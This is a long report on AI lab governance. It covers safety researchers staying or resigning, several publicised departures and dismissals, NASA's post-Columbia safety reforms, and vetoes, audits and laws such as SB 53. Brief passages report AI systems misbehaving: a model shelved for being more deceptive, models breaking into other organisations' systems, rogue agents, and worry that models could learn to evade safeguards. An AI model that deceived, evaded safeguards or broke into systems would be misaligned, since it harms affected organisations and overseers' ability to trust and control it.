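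He thinks the ten can still do something, because start-ups often let people work on whatever they think is useful. They have little political capital, so they must make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. They could monitor how the company uses its own models, or use those models for safety research. They could also collect concrete evidence of danger, which might create the political will the company lacks. One commenter replied that a very irresponsible company might forbid the research or stop them publishing such evidence, though it might also dismiss evidence produced elsewhere.

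Other commenters thought Shlegeris had overestimated the ten researchers' influence. In a company with 1,000 researchers, ten would get 1% of the computing power if it were divided equally. Shlegeris had suggested 3%, because he thought some of their requests would be so obviously reasonable that managers would grant them. Rohin Shah estimated 0.3%, because he expected the company to consider their work less useful than everyone else's, but he thought this was still enough for useful safety research.

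Shah's main objection was that almost everything useful disturbs other people's work. His one partial exception was checking the company's internal use of its models after the fact, because this would slow down few colleagues. Another commenter doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve much. Those who agreed that a well-chosen ten could do more thought that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

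These replies lower the estimate of what the ten can do, but not to zero. They also mean that each person's decision depends on who else works there. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, but not against leaving Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable safety measures in place. The tenth safety researcher at a careless company may therefore matter more than the hundredth at a careful one, though the careful company is a much more pleasant place to work.

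Shlegeris had talked to many people who left AI companies they considered too incautious. He said most left because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and that they rarely criticised the company afterwards. Some commenters disagreed, and one counted about six people who had publicly condemned OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left. A former OpenAI employee added that he had lost trust in the company's leaders but had not left over its safety policies. If he had left over them, he wrote, he would first have checked what security measures the company had and made specific objections internally. Without such objections, executives learn very little from a resignation because they don't know what would have prevented it.

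### What a lab gains from its safety staff

Some critics think safety researchers should not join these companies in the first place. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Managers can also order a safety researcher to do product work she never signed up for. And she will find it hard to think independently if she works long hours among equally well-paid colleagues.

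The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, which lists vacancies at the labs, disagreed. One of its staff replied that a job at a lab, sometimes even one outside safety, can be the best career step for some of its readers. Its published advice tells them to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Ellen objected that many people apply straight from the vacancy without reading the advice.

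Another defender argued that if the safety researcher turned the job down, the lab would hire someone less skilled and less worried, and would still advertise its concern for safety, just a little less convincingly. He thought that people in an organisation tend to converge in their beliefs, so a few persuasive pessimists could make everyone else more cautious. Ellen expects the pessimists to move towards their colleagues' views instead. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how many pessimists there are and whether they work together.

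The replacement argument also limits what the defender can claim. If the lab can easily find someone almost as good, a researcher who joins adds little to its reputation or its safety. Someone famous adds more to both. Ellen answered that researchers shouldn't make the choice individually, because the public would notice if a whole community of safety researchers, and the organisations that advise them, stopped endorsing jobs at the labs. Nobody has tried this, and the labs might carry on with less cautious staff.

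The same defender thought that people worried about AI might do more good in capabilities jobs. People in those jobs see projects that safety staff don't, and colleagues can't dismiss them as people whose job is to worry.

### A letter that the executives signed

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement also said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace progress across the whole frontier. It had 1,171 signatures at one early count and more than 1,300 by September.

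Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, the two non-profits that helped to organise the appeal, attracted senior people including Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

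Many people could sign the statement because it asked only for preparations for a possible slowdown, not for a slowdown now. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this distinction essential to the statement's success. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred planning to panicking, even though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive.

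The letter was also addressed to Washington, so no employer had to grant or refuse anything. Amodei had signed it himself, so it could hardly put pressure on him. It could still help with the problem it described. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped to establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. A chief executive who thinks his rivals would never slow down has a reason to keep racing, but he may reconsider if their chief scientists say publicly that they want the option to slow down.

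OpenAI's staff had used a much stronger form of collective voice in November 2023, when they threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. They had a specific demand and jobs waiting for them. An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose a delay would cost a company $50 million and losing a good researcher would cost it $10 million. If one researcher threatens to resign and her manager sees a 30% chance that she means it, ignoring her costs $3 million on average. If 20 researchers make the same threat, ignoring them costs $60 million on average, more than the delay would. If job offers raise the chance that each of them means it to 80%, seven researchers are enough.

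Safety researchers may have less leverage when they threaten to quit than the people who build the models. Their departure hurts the company less in the short run, and an executive who finds them a nuisance may not mind losing them. Their best job offers also tend to come from other frontier labs, and a manager may doubt that someone who objects to the AI race would resign in protest and then join another lab in that race.

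### Two people who left in public

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was a capabilities researcher who had worked on pretraining for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last few months at Anthropic. In a thread on X, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that can improve itself.

Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI did not fully grasp the stakes. At Anthropic, he said, people understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company shouldn't take on everyone's behalf, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more achievable, but he thought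 governments might need a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities to prevent a global race. He ended by asking researchers at the labs whether they would stay quiet or use the moment to demand different conditions.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly backed the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees were more worried the more senior they were. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

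Their support made Coxon's posts harder to dismiss as the complaint of one unhappy employee. It also showed that a researcher can say much the same thing in public and keep her job, at least for a while at Anthropic. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Since the head of the company largely accepted the warning, the remaining dispute was over whether a careful company should stay in the race, which an adviser can't settle with better test results.

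David Robinson left OpenAI in October. He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. In his essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he concedes that such resignations have become "something of a cliché".

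Robinson criticised the habits of mind behind what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. He thought this approach came from people who had succeeded through extreme confidence and expected to solve each problem as it arose. He believed advanced AI needs precautions more like those in aviation and nuclear power, and he asked AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of other industries. He also wanted new science, before anyone builds much more capable systems, to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching. Business Today quotes his view that people need to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws".

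OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said, in a statement carried by Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks earlier, which supports that claim. But this doesn't fully answer Robinson's objection that the company discovers its limits by reaching them.

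His own career fits part of Ellen's argument. Outsiders learned a great deal about OpenAI's models from the safety reports he oversaw, and the reports also helped the company look careful. He kept producing them for years before concluding that the company wasn't careful enough. A critic could say he should have left sooner, but few people could then have described its culture from such close experience.

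### What it costs to speak

Employees of AI companies hold much of their wealth in shares that they receive gradually, so quitting early can be very expensive. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had fully vested and about ten weeks before the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. He kept his stake in OpenAI, which he described at Stanford University in November as "blood money". The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he promised to give its full value to AI safety organisations after people mocked him for keeping it. Colleagues can't easily tell whether a researcher who stays quiet until her shares vest is acting on principle or on self-interest, and she may not be sure herself.

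Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's net worth. The terms became public soon afterwards, and OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

Current employees have since spoken much more freely. On 10 September 2026 Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, another alignment researcher, who had warned publicly about self-improving AI. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* collects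 their posts.

OpenAI said it fired the three researchers over how they handled sensitive information. Korbak had been its technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the three researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni thinks they lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. OpenAI says its investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but it has not published the evidence.

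Outsiders can't judge who is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other staff, because they don't know exactly where the limit lies and may hold back more than they need to. OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, one of them from the Superalignment team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

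OpenAI says it allows opinions but punishes the unauthorised release of information. Any company with trade secrets would draw a similar line. But sceptics find logs and test results more convincing than opinions, and researchers who say publicly that they are frightened risk punishment if they release the evidence that would explain why.

A California law, SB 53, has protected some disclosures since January 2026. Frontier developers may not retaliate against an employee who reports, with reasonable cause, that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing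 about the report.

These special protections cover only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't mention social media posts or material shared with an outside evaluator. An employee who merely thinks a decision is bad may have nothing to report, as with Anthropic's internal channel, and the invented tester with her 14 logs would probably have no case.

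### Attention and decisions

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press article that Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By 13 September paddo counted 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received. Few other warnings about AI have spread so widely, although views are not the same as readers.

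Politicians responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International reported in *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) that three senators who had disagreed about AI backed the same safety bill. New York's city council speaker invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on a package of local AI bills. But President Trump largely dismissed the warnings as fearmongering, Hallas writes in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (2026).

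In November's elections the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of the voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear on 1 December how lawmakers would respond. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Coxon may have helped to make AI an election issue, but so did rogue agents and new data centres in people's towns.

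The companies changed less. The clearest concession came in September, when Amodei said Anthropic would let outside evaluators such as METR check whether it kept its safety commitments and how well aligned its models were. Altman made a similar promise, and by November OpenAI had what Zvi, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". Coxon's resignation may have prompted Amodei's plan, which he announced within days of it. But he had already signed the July letter, and both companies had paused some work after their models broke into other organisations' systems, so he might have made the same offer a few weeks later if Coxon had stayed.

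Neither company left the race, and both had released new frontier models by the day of Anthropic's stock market debut in November. Anthropic had also drafted a federal bill that would override significant parts of state AI law. Its critics complained that the bill and its enormous purchases of computing power contradicted its warnings. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts Amodei's long reply to one of them, Nathan Calvin, in which Amodei pointed to decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Some of those decisions came before Coxon resigned, so they are evidence of Anthropic's general caution and not of Coxon's influence.

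The July letter has a similar record. Its signatories asked for international tools to control the pace of AI development, and two months later the leading companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to regulate themselves. Robinson's essay is even harder to connect with any decision. OpenAI's staged safety reviews, announced in November, are closer to the precautions he wanted, but the company began rewriting its rules well before he left.

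Coxon has concluded that "the only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action". He told AFP that he would ideally do safety research but that there isn't enough time. Outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its debut, he said that the company should refuse to build AI that improves itself. A threat to leave is stronger when it comes with a specific demand like this one, but by then he no longer worked there.

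Leaving would probably achieve more for someone in his old position than for most safety researchers. Anthropic could replace a pretraining researcher who had been there a few months, so he gave up little influence inside the company, and his criticism was more credible because safety wasn't his job. Hubinger would give up much more. He leads a research team, can see evidence that outsiders can't, and has already said publicly what he thinks the odds are. If he resigned, he would get a few days of headlines, and Anthropic would choose his successor. But his reason for staying holds only if he can keep speaking and his colleagues act on his warnings more than the American government acted on Ball's.

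## Would binding powers work better than advice?

A safety researcher who stays at a frontier lab still depends on others to act on her warnings. A lab or a government could reduce that dependence in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who holds the power | What triggers it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The head of safety | Her judgement that a launch is too dangerous | Executives appoint someone who rarely objects, or colleagues stop confiding in her |
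| Default block | Whoever judges the test results | A model reaches a stated level of capability | The company changes the rule or chooses easy tests |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | A scheduled review or a complaint from staff | Managers capture the auditors, or the directors don't act |
| Outside oversight | Evaluators or regulators whom the company doesn't employ | A contract, a law or an incident | They lack access, expertise or the power to stop a launch |

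### The argument over a veto

Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind only advises. He told 80,000 Hours that asking about a veto implies that safety researchers are adversaries of their own company and need hard power to get the right result, whatever everyone else thinks. He doesn't think that is a healthy way to run a company. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the information they need to decide well.

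Safety staff with a veto might also hear about fewer problems. They learn a good deal from colleagues who mention problems informally. An engineer who tells an adviser about an odd test result may get help with it, but if the person he tells can cancel the launch, he puts his whole team's work at risk. He therefore has a reason to say nothing until he is sure the problem is real.

Shah's account suits a company whose leaders want to decide well and mainly lack information. But leaders may have the information and still have strong reasons to disregard it, such as a rival's imminent release or a fundraising round. Advice is weakest when those pressures are greatest, and rushed launches are more likely to be dangerous. A chief executive who already follows good advice would lose little by giving a veto to an adviser with good judgement. The veto would change decisions mainly when the chief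 executive had bad incentives or the adviser had bad judgement, and people who disagree about vetoes often disagree about which problem is more common.

Shah accepts that companies need checking, and he favours outside evaluators partly because they don't share the biases of people inside a company. He objects to his own team holding binding power, but that doesn't mean he trusts executives to get it right.

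### Who would get the job?

Another objection to a veto is that it changes who gets appointed. Executives can tolerate a sharp, independent critic if they can overrule her, but if she could stop a launch, they might prefer somebody who finds fewer problems.

As an invented example, suppose an adviser without a veto finds 80% of serious faults and executives act on half of her warnings. She prevents 40% of the faults from reaching users. Her replacement has a veto and uses it whenever he finds a serious fault. He prevents more faults than she did if he finds more than 40% of them, even though she found 80%. But if executives had acted on 90% of her warnings, she would have prevented 72%, and he would need to find more than that.

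The objection is therefore strongest at companies that already listen. At a company that ignores nearly all advice, even a mediocre official with a veto should be an improvement. But its executives also have the most reason to choose someone who finds almost no faults, or who finds them and is afraid to use the veto. A veto probably helps there only if someone other than those executives appoints the holder, pays the staff and decides when the term ends. The calculation also leaves out the harm of stopping sound launches, which would count against a nervous or careless veto-holder.

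### What NASA tried after Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that might have proved it. The investigators thought that NASA should instead have demanded proof that the shuttle was safe.

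The engineers' warning also got shorter as it passed up to management, from a 40-minute first briefing to a three-minute version for the managers in charge of the mission. One slide mentioned only at the bottom that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the test objects used for the damage estimates. Safety staff attended the meetings but said very little.

NASA had assured the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem". Formally, this was a stronger power than most safety researchers in AI labs have. But the shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who were supposed to oversee it, and its budget determined how much of their work it could "buy". One official held four posts across the programme, a space centre and NASA headquarters, and was expected to give an independent assessment of work that included their own.

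After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission asked NASA for a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programmes. NASA created an office but did not give its head direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on the programmes for money. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight, which would have amounted to a veto over every launch.

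The investigators agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations, but they thought the third key was an imperfect solution. Their main proposal was an independent Technical Engineering Authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The authority would write the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only it could grant waivers, which are permissions to depart from a standard. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would not be responsible for cost or schedule.

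Waivers mattered because NASA had granted them for 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 critical items, whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Whoever controls waivers can influence a project whenever an engineer wants an exception, long before launch day. An AI lab could copy this by requiring a product team to get the safety team's permission before shortening an evaluation or training a model in a way that the company's standards discouraged. The safety team could then influence early decisions that a launch veto would come too late to change.

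The investigators based the idea partly on the US Navy, whose nuclear reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy also gives control of technical requirements to people with no stake in cost or schedule. The programme's director serves for at least eight years. The investigators valued this long tenure because it preserves knowledge, but it must also make the director harder to replace with someone more compliant. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, serves a one-year term. But the Navy is weaker evidence than its record suggests, because the investigators picked organisations that had succeeded and did not look for accident-prone ones with a similar structure.

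### What later reviews of NASA found

NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority, but people in the shuttle programme soon showed how a determined organisation can get round a strict rule. *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005) reports that seven of the 26 outside experts who checked NASA's preparations to fly again added a scathing annex to the final report. Their annex to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) says that the programme had become reluctant to add waivers because critics kept complaining about the number. The fuel tank team therefore listed its unresolved problems in a "Verification Limitations Document" and said that this removed the need for waivers. At a review in February 2005, a senior manager remarked that items didn't have to be certified to fly, and nobody in the room contradicted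 this.

The seven were criticising the programme's leaders, not the new authority, which had barely begun work. When the shuttle Discovery launched that July, it shed dangerous pieces of foam and NASA grounded the fleet again. Coppinger reported in Flight International that Thomas Stafford, one of the group's two leaders, suggested the new authority could take over monitoring NASA's progress.

Twelve years later, the old conflict of interest had returned. GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017), a review by the audit office that works for Congress, reported that the technical authorities for engineering and safety in NASA's new exploration effort also had jobs in the programmes they oversaw, and so had to worry about cost and schedule. They lacked the independence that the investigators had demanded after seven people died. NASA replied that the arrangement had worked well, but the review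 led it to separate the engineering roles in February 2018 and the safety roles in March 2019.

NASA had more trouble in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA decided the capsule was not safe enough to bring them home, so they stayed in orbit for more than eight months and returned on another spacecraft. In that decision, NASA clearly put caution ahead of finishing a successful test. But in February 2026 NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failures had been in the agency's own leadership and decision-making, and that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds", as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports.

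Starliner offers limited evidence about the technical authority, because Isaacman also blamed the contract, weak technical oversight and the hardware. Nobody can say how many dangerous flights the authority prevented, either. But the history supports the investigators' view that safety staff need their own funding, and it suggests that an organisation will gradually undo their independence unless somebody outside keeps checking.

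### A launch that waits for the test results

A lab can also withhold a model until it passes stated tests, which puts the burden of proof on those who say it is safe, as the Columbia investigators wanted. Current safety frameworks do this in part for the most severe risks.

Shah doubts that fixed rules would work well, because experts keep changing their minds about what is safe. Two or three years before his interview, many people in the field wanted to add research on AI alignment to training data, so that models could help with such research. Many now want to filter it out, because they worry that a model might learn to imitate the malicious AIs in those texts or evade the safeguards they describe. A company that had bound itself to the first policy would have been stuck with a mistake. Shah also expects clever people under pressure to find a way around any rule, unless it is so strict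 that the company refuses to accept it.

He also sees little need to run every test just before launch, when evaluators are short of time. Because capabilities improve fairly smoothly, he thinks a company can set its danger threshold with a margin and rely on tests from a month ago or tests of the previous model. He makes an exception for a model's tendency to behave badly, which a small change in post-training can alter a great deal. If a company's argument for safety depends on the model behaving well, it has to test that exact model. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, so OpenAI shelved it.

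Shah also thinks a misaligned model could do more damage inside the company, where it may have many permissions, than in public use. A rule that blocks only public release would come too late to prevent that damage.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A self-imposed block is also weak because the company can remove it. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that pledge in the February 2026 rewrite, and would now hold back for safety only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors.

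Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. This is a serious argument, because if a careful company pauses and its rivals don't, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the careful one will have less money for safety research and less influence over governments.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told the magazine that he understood the change but it worried him. He thought that without a threshold that forces a halt, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Arguably, a pledge that lapses when rivals are close also stops binding a company just when it is tempted to cut corners. Crippen and colleagues had seen something similar at NASA, where managers turned mandatory targets into "goals" once the targets became difficult. They thought this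 taught everyone that nothing was mandatory.

In an interview before the rewrite, Shah had already cited Anthropic as proof that a company can get out of its commitments. He thought the earlier softening of Anthropic's policy had been good for safety, and that the mistake was promising so much in 2023. His host, Rob Wiblin, later added that the new version mostly drops the word "commitment", for reasons related to Shah's.

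Kaplan and Painter are answering different questions, and both have a point. Kaplan may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, and Painter may be right that the company no longer has a reliable brake. Advisers at Anthropic have lost some leverage. Before February, they could tell the chief executive that the company had promised to stop. Now they can insist on a published explanation, and on approval from the board and the trust if that explanation relies heavily on what rivals are doing.

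### Auditors who work for the board

Board directors usually work part-time and learn about risks from the executives they are meant to supervise. In Schuett's proposal for internal audit, a chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and a chief auditor would tell it how much to trust that report.

Auditors could examine several possible weaknesses in how an AI lab tests its models. The lab may not have tested for some dangerous ability at all, or its tests may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. The people who run the tests may have helped build the model and may play down bad results, perhaps without realising it. Schuett suggests that auditors question how the lab chooses its tests, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and sit in when staff discuss what the results mean.

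Auditors could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Schuett argues that because a pause is so expensive, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate, and they may tick the boxes without doing the work. In the invented case of the 14 false spreadsheet checks, an auditor who compared the tester's logs with the launch papers would notice if somebody had reduced those checks to a line under "known issues".

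Schuett acknowledges that few people understand both AI and auditing, that executives and senior researchers may find auditors annoying, and that auditors' findings can delay a product. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that could have added weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company.

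*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) identifies four practical details a lab would still have to settle: what the auditors should cover beyond tests of individual models, how much technical information they can see, whether they should come from inside or outside the company, and how often they should report. Outsiders are more independent but increase the risk of leaks, and frequent audits stay up to date but interrupt people's work.

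Internal audit seems best suited to slow problems, such as a safety team that never gets the computing power it was promised. It is less useful ten days before a launch, because auditors can only inform the directors, who then have to act. OpenAI's directors found in November 2023 that even a clear legal power is hard to use against a united staff. A lab that appointed auditors and then weakened its safety team would probably be worse off. In 1999 a team that reviewed NASA's shuttle programme argued that its safety organisation should go back to being an independent overseer and not merely a "safety auditor".

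### What outsiders can enforce

Shah prefers outside auditors to fixed commitments. He thinks details matter so much in AI that only people who have studied a company for a long time can tell whether its practices are good. Wiblin compared this with central banks, whose experts are in constant contact with the banks they supervise, and Shah said that was almost exactly what he wanted. If governments won't go that far, he would settle for better public scorecards. His favourite is AI Lab Watch, for which one man, Zach Stein-Perlman, reads the companies' safety documents line by line.

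Shah also sees a risk in giving outsiders too much access. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons produces dangerous information, and many evaluators can't protect it as well as Google can. The comparison with central banks has another limit, since a bank supervisor has legal powers and an AI evaluator usually has only a contract.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 come closest to Shah's idea. They could help an internal adviser considerably. If the head of product knows that METR will read the same logs, he can't count on her objection staying inside the company, and if the evaluators reach the same conclusion, her warning is harder to dismiss as one cautious person's opinion. But she must be free to talk to them, and the dispute over Tomek Korbak's dealings with METR leaves OpenAI's staff unsure how free they are. Until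 the companies say what staff may tell an embedded evaluator, careful employees will probably say too little.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An adviser would benefit if her company took all three seriously. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives her little to cite if the company does not.

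California's SB 53 is more useful. Besides protecting some whistleblowers, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An adviser can therefore tell the head of product that skipping a test promised in the framework would break the law, and a company lawyer may agree. Staff in responsible AI teams found that this kind of argument worked better than almost any other. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

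SB 53 is weak because each company writes the framework it has to follow. A company can weaken the text as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge, though it does prevent a company from quietly ignoring a rule that is still on its website. The fines are also tiny. A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation. Embarrassment and the cost of an investigation probably deter executives more.

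The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, tell a company to reduce a serious risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. Companies that disobey face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which would give its finance director a reason to consider the safety team's objections.

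The Commission is unlikely to step in over a single launch that is ten days away, and it has had little time to show how firmly it will use these powers. An adviser benefits more immediately from the duties that the powers enforce. If her company follows the European code of practice, which has a rule on resources for risk staff, she can present a request for more test runs as a matter of compliance.

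Of all these measures, European and Californian law help an adviser most today, because an executive who rejects her advice may have to answer to someone he can't fire. Embedded evaluators could help her more in daily work if staff can speak to them freely. But all these measures focus on severe risks, so the tester with the false spreadsheet checks would still have to persuade the head of product.
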